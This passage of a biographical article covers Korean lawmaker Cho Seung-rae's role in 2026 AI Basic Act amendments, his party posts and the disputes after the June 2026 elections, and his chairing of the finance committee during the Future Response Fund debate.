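The act partly addresses this. It gave companies a year to prepare and lets them ask the ministry whether a system is high-impact. The low fines help less, because a company that intends to obey the law will spend money on compliance whatever the fine. A small firm might find the documentation expensive even if it never receives an order.

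Business and civil society groups both found the duties too vague. The civil society groups doubted that the duties would make anyone accountable and wanted them spelled out and backed by penalties, while business wanted fewer duties. The act left much of the detail to decrees and guidelines, so the argument continued after it passed.

### The argument since January 2026

안 (2026) reported in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* that members filed nine bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026 to amend the act. Four of the sponsors, Kim Sung-won, Lee Hoon-ki, Kim Woo-young and Ahn Cheol-soo, had also sponsored bills among the original 19.

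Some of the amendments would tighten the law. Kim Sung-won wants the state to designate and manage AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Another bill would make companies set limits in advance on what AI agents may do, and a third would classify systems that assign work and manage staff as high-impact. Other amendments would ease the law. Kim Woo-young's bill would drop the labelling duty where AI has only helped with simple editing, such as colour correction. Ahn's would split the duty between developers, who would add a machine-readable mark, and service providers, who would add a visible one.

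In September 2026 the Democrat Cha Ji-ho and 11 colleagues proposed a separate law on AI in public services. It would let people demand an explanation or a review of an AI decision (김, 2026, *국회, 'AI기본사회법' 발의…공공서비스·국민 권리 강화*). Hwang Hee's 2024 bill had included similar rights, and the civil society groups had identified it as the only one of the 11 bills that did.

Under a government framework announced on 6 November, ministries are to rely first on the AI Basic Act and other existing laws, and propose separate legislation only for gaps such as defence and national security, according to Seoul Shinmun's *AI 입법 중복 막는다…정부, 기본법 중심 정비* (2026).

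## Party offices and the finance committee chair

Cho became the Democrats' chief spokesperson in August 2024 under Lee Jae-myung, then the party's leader, and held the post until the presidential election of June 2025, which Lee won. The AI Basic Act passed about four months after Cho took the job. The post is the earliest party-wide office in The Asia Business Daily's summary of his career.

The chief spokesperson heads a team of spokespeople, briefs reporters and announces the leader's decisions. In August 2026, for example, a later chief spokesperson, Park Sung-joon, told reporters whom the new leader had picked for the party's top jobs. Cho spoke for the main opposition party throughout the crisis that ran from President Yoon's declaration of martial law, through his impeachment, to the Constitutional Court's decision in April 2025 to remove him.

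After the election he became spokesperson for the National Policy Planning Committee. Lee had taken office the day after the vote, without the usual handover period, so the committee acted as a transition team, turning his campaign promises into a programme. Because it was a government body, Cho now had to explain an administration's plans instead of attacking them.

### Secretary-general under Jung Chung-rae

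On 3 August 2025 Jung Chung-rae, the party's new leader, made Cho secretary-general. Jung knew him from the science committee and called him "extremely meticulous and competent in his work". He said Cho was the right person to lead the party to victory in the local elections, which were ten months away. Cho promised to do that and to support the president, and said he wanted members to feel proud as "owners of the party".

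The job included running elections and keeping the membership rolls that determine who can vote in a leadership contest. Both duties caused him trouble within a year.

### The June 2026 elections and the party's review

On 3 June 2026, voters elected governors, mayors and councils and filled some vacant Assembly seats. Kim Yong, a close associate of President Lee, called the result effectively a defeat for the Democrats. Segye Ilbo's *野 맡았던 정무·재경·국방위도 차지* (2026) read the vote as a demand that both main parties cooperate and show restraint, which suggests a mixed result more than a rout. By either account, the result fell short of the victory Jung had appointed Cho to deliver.

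Two contests caused much of the bitterness inside the party. One was in Pyeongtaek-eul, south of Seoul, where the Democrat Kim Yong-nam lost an Assembly race. Kang Deuk-gu, a member of the party's supreme council, accused Jung of ignoring Kim's request for help. Song Young-gil, a former leader who was expected to run again, also blamed the leadership.

The other was the race for governor of North Jeolla Province. The party had expelled Kim Kwan-young, who then ran as an independent against its candidate, Lee Won-taek. Kim alleged that the leadership had disciplined him more harshly than Lee. Song said during the campaign that Kim was still a Democrat in the end. Jung's allies called the remark an act against the party.

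The argument over blame soon merged with the leadership election due on 17 August, in which Jung's likely main rival was Prime Minister Kim Min-seok. At a closed meeting on 11 June, some Democratic lawmakers said Jung should resign if he wanted a second term, so that the contest would be fair. The next day Hwang Myung-sun, another supreme council member, urged the leaders not to run again.

At a press conference on 14 June, Cho responded to calls for Jung Chung-rae to resign. According to Pressian's *與 지도부, '정청래 사퇴론'에* (2026), he said the party's rules set no deadline for a leader seeking re-election to resign. Lee Jae-myung had resigned in the same position, but Cho called that only a precedent. He added that if Jung resigned, every party official, including himself, would have to resign too, and he questioned whether newcomers could keep the party running. He said he did not know whether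 Jung would stand for re-election.

He may well have been right about the rules, but that didn't address the critics' objection. They were asking for a fair contest, and a leader can have an unfair advantage without breaking any rule. The argument from continuity was better, although it would apply equally to any leader who ran again, including Lee.

Cho also defended the campaign in Pyeongtaek, saying that the leadership had supported Kim Yong-nam and that Jung had attended the opening of the candidate's office. In turn, he asked the critics why they had cheered for Kim Kwan-young in North Jeolla and why requests to help Lee Won-taek had gone unanswered.

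At the same press conference, Cho said the party's official review of the elections would cover preparation, candidate selection, the running of primaries and the campaign itself. It would also examine how government officials' messages and conduct had affected public opinion. According to NewsTomato, he told reporters that leaving this out would produce only half an evaluation.

His main example was news stories, published around early voting, about the prime minister quitting to run for party leader. Cho asked what such stories would do to an election in progress, and argued that they must be accurate if the people concerned had not denied them. He exempted President Lee, who in his view had done little beyond encouraging people to vote. He accepted that Jung and the leadership bore the greatest responsibility.

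Pressian interpreted the remarks as an attack on Kim Min-seok, and Cho's comments about "cracks" in Pyeongtaek and North Jeolla as an attack on Song. That seems right, since the examples pointed to Jung's two likely opponents, but the article included no response from Kim or Song. Four days earlier, Kim had complained that the Assembly was passing laws more slowly than expected, which Pressian interpreted as a possible dig at Jung.

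If the prime minister's plans really did lose votes for the party, a review that ignored them would have been incomplete. But Cho was poorly placed to make that case, because he had run the party's election operations and served one of the likely contenders. Both roles gave him a reason to want others to take some of the blame.

On 13 June President Lee wrote that a governing party should concentrate on the "language of responsibility". Many took this as a rebuke to Jung, who had said three days earlier that "the people are eternal and governments are short", a line he had also used around the removal of two conservative presidents. According to iNews24's *조승래 "李, '여당 책임의 언어'는 본인 다짐* (2026), Cho replied that Lee was expressing his own resolve as a member of the ruling party, and that narrowing the message to one person distorted it and used the president for other political purposes.

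Cho resigned as secretary-general on 24 June. 이데일리's *조승래, 민주당 사무총장직 사퇴* (2026) reported that he wrote he had some regrets about the job but none about how he had done it, because he had worked only for the party and its members. Kim Min-seok won the party leadership in August. On 18 August, his second day as leader, he appointed Han Jeong-ae secretary-general. Han is a fourth-term member from Seoul and was until recently the party's policy chief.

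### "Ghost members", Shincheonji and the data leak

Cho's management of the membership rolls became an issue in the leadership election, although he was not a candidate. Some YouTubers had been claiming since August or September 2025 that the party had 770,000 "ghost members", and critics accused Cho of tolerating them. In July 2026 people also began posting comments that linked him to Shincheonji, a Korean religious movement.

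The second accusation came at a sensitive time. On the day Cho resigned, 이데일리 also reported the arrest of Shincheonji's leader, Lee Man-hee, over allegations that he had ordered 50,000 followers to join the People Power Party. Because that case concerned a different party, it doesn't support a claim about Cho or the Democrats.

Cho denied everything in a Facebook post on 22 July. He wrote that the Shincheonji comments had appeared without warning the day before and that he didn't know what he was supposed to explain. He warned that he would show no leniency to anyone spreading falsehoods.

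According to iNews24, Cho said that as secretary-general he had ordered a check for ghost members among all the party's "rights members", who can vote in its internal elections. Staff searched for shared addresses, bank accounts and phone numbers, then asked the members who shared them to explain. The party removed the voting rights of 54,000 who did not. It also looked into whether Shincheonji, the Unification Church or other religious groups had signed up followers in large numbers.

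The figure of 54,000 is about 7% of the alleged 770,000. It shows that Cho's office found a real problem and acted on it, which is hard to reconcile with the accusation that he ignored it. It doesn't establish how many improper registrations there were, because it comes from Cho himself and a search for duplicates would miss a false member with a separate address, account and phone.

Cho also acknowledged a gap in identifying people who belong to two parties. The parties would have to submit their membership lists to a public body such as the election commission, or exchange them with one another. He said either would be difficult because members must consent to sharing their data.

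He also denied pushing up the deposit that candidates paid to enter the leadership race. The committee responsible for the deposit was formed on 26 June, two days after he left. If those dates are correct, he had no official part in the decision.

Nobody disputed that personal information on 17,088 people had leaked from Blue Wave, the party's online community for members. On 9 August Cho apologised and said he felt a heavy responsibility as the secretary-general at the time, according to Segye Ilbo. Kim Min-seok, by then a candidate for leader, said members could have no sovereignty in the party unless it protected their information. He blamed the Jung leadership and promised to put things right.

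Kim had an obvious interest in making this criticism eight days before the vote, but it was fair. Cho's job had included protecting members' data, and he accepted that. His apology doesn't establish that he caused the leak or knew about the weakness behind it.

### The chair and its powers

The Assembly elected Cho chair of its Finance, Economy and Planning Committee on 30 June 2026, six days after he left party office. The Democrats had announced their nominees for 11 of the 18 chairs that day. *법사위원장 서영교…與, 상임위원장 11곳 선출 강행* (최, 2026) reports that the party left the other seven to the opposition, basing the split on each party's share of seats.

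김 (2026) reported in *국회, 與 주도로 법사위 서영교 등 11명 상임위원장 선출...국민의힘 불참* that the People Power Party boycotted the vote because it wanted the judiciary committee's chair back. The party also lost the finance chair, which it had held in the first half of the term. When Cho presided over the finance committee on 7 July, the opposition seats were empty. The boycott lasted until 21 July, when the parties agreed on a special prosecutor for a case involving the election commission. The Assembly filled most of the remaining chairs two days later.

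The finance committee handles tax and public finance bills and holds the confirmation hearing for the finance minister. It can summon the finance minister and the planning and budget minister for questioning, as it did on 28 September. It also conducts the first review of the budgets for the bodies it oversees. A separate committee, chaired by Lee Kwang-jae since June, handles the national budget as a whole. AI bills normally go to the science committee, now led by Song Ki-heon.

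Cho's powers as chair are mostly procedural. Under the National Assembly Act, a chair presides over meetings, keeps order, and sets the agenda and meeting times in consultation with the parties' secretaries. He can influence when a bill advances, but he has one vote, like every other member.

The committee did not finish forming its subcommittees until 8 September, about 100 days into the new half-term. To settle the matter, the parties agreed to take turns chairing the subcommittee that reviews budgets and funds, according to 이데일리. The committee could then work on a property tax plan that would treat people who live in their only home differently from those who don't, and on the largest item before it, the Future Response Fund.

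### The Future Response Fund

A boom in semiconductors had brought in far more tax than the government expected. The government proposed to put the extra money into a fund that would cover later shortfalls and long-term spending on young people, new sources of growth and the regions. In October it was planning for the fund to take in about 162 trillion won in its first year.

In August, 신 (2026) reported in *미래대응기금 두고 여야 충돌* that the Democrats called the fund a reservoir that would stabilise public finances, while the People Power Party called it a trick to escape the Assembly's control. Jang Dong-hyuk, the opposition leader, later described it as the president's "pocket money". According to iNews24, the government replied that the Assembly would review and approve the fund's budget as it does for any other public fund.

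The opposition found some support in Cho's own committee. Segye Ilbo reported on 4 October that the committee's review report on the legislation warned of unstable income for the fund, wide government discretion and weak control by the Assembly. The committee's professional staff normally write such reports, so the warnings were more than a partisan complaint, but they are little evidence of Cho's own view.

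Cooperation broke down in November. On the 18th, the Democrats held a budget subcommittee meeting without the opposition, and the next day the full committee passed the 2027 budgets for the bodies under its supervision with only Democratic votes. Bae Jun-young, the opposition's secretary, protested to Cho during the meeting. The People Power Party members then issued a statement blaming Cho and the Democrats for a "snatched" vote, according to iNews24.

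Their most specific complaint was that the budget included money for two new funds, one for strategic export finance and one for rewarding whistleblowers, before the Assembly had passed the laws to create them. Their objection to the order was reasonable, but the committee's vote was only a first stage, so the Assembly still had time to pass the laws before the money became available. The members also demanded that the subcommittee stop its work until the parties had settled the Future Response Fund bill and related changes to the National Finance Act.

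The Assembly passed an amended version of the fund bill on 2 December by 158 votes to 95, with nine abstentions, according to 이데일리's *미래대응기금 설치법, 본회의 통과…찬성 158인* (2026). The parties had agreed beforehand to limit the government's power to change the fund's spending plan on its own and to allow spare money to be used to repay government debt, Newspim's *미래대응기금법 국회 본회의 통과* (2026) reported.

The first change responds to the warning about weak control. Income remains unstable, because spending rules cannot make chip profits last. 임 (2026), in *201.5조 '미래대응기금' 닻 올렸지만*, put the final size of the fund at 201.5 trillion won and said national debt could grow if the extra revenue stops in 2029. The Assembly also added a net 4.1 trillion won to the 2027 budget, an increase the government will cover from the fund's reserves.

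According to 박 (2026), in *825조 예산, 미래기금 손봤지만*, some experts considered the result a reasonable compromise, while others objected that the state would still be borrowing to build up savings.

None of the committee's reported decisions up to early December was specifically about AI or research spending. The fund's money for new sources of growth could go to either, depending on later spending plans. Cho's 2024 promise to reserve more than 5% of the national budget for research would require more than 41 trillion won of the 825 trillion won budget for 2027.
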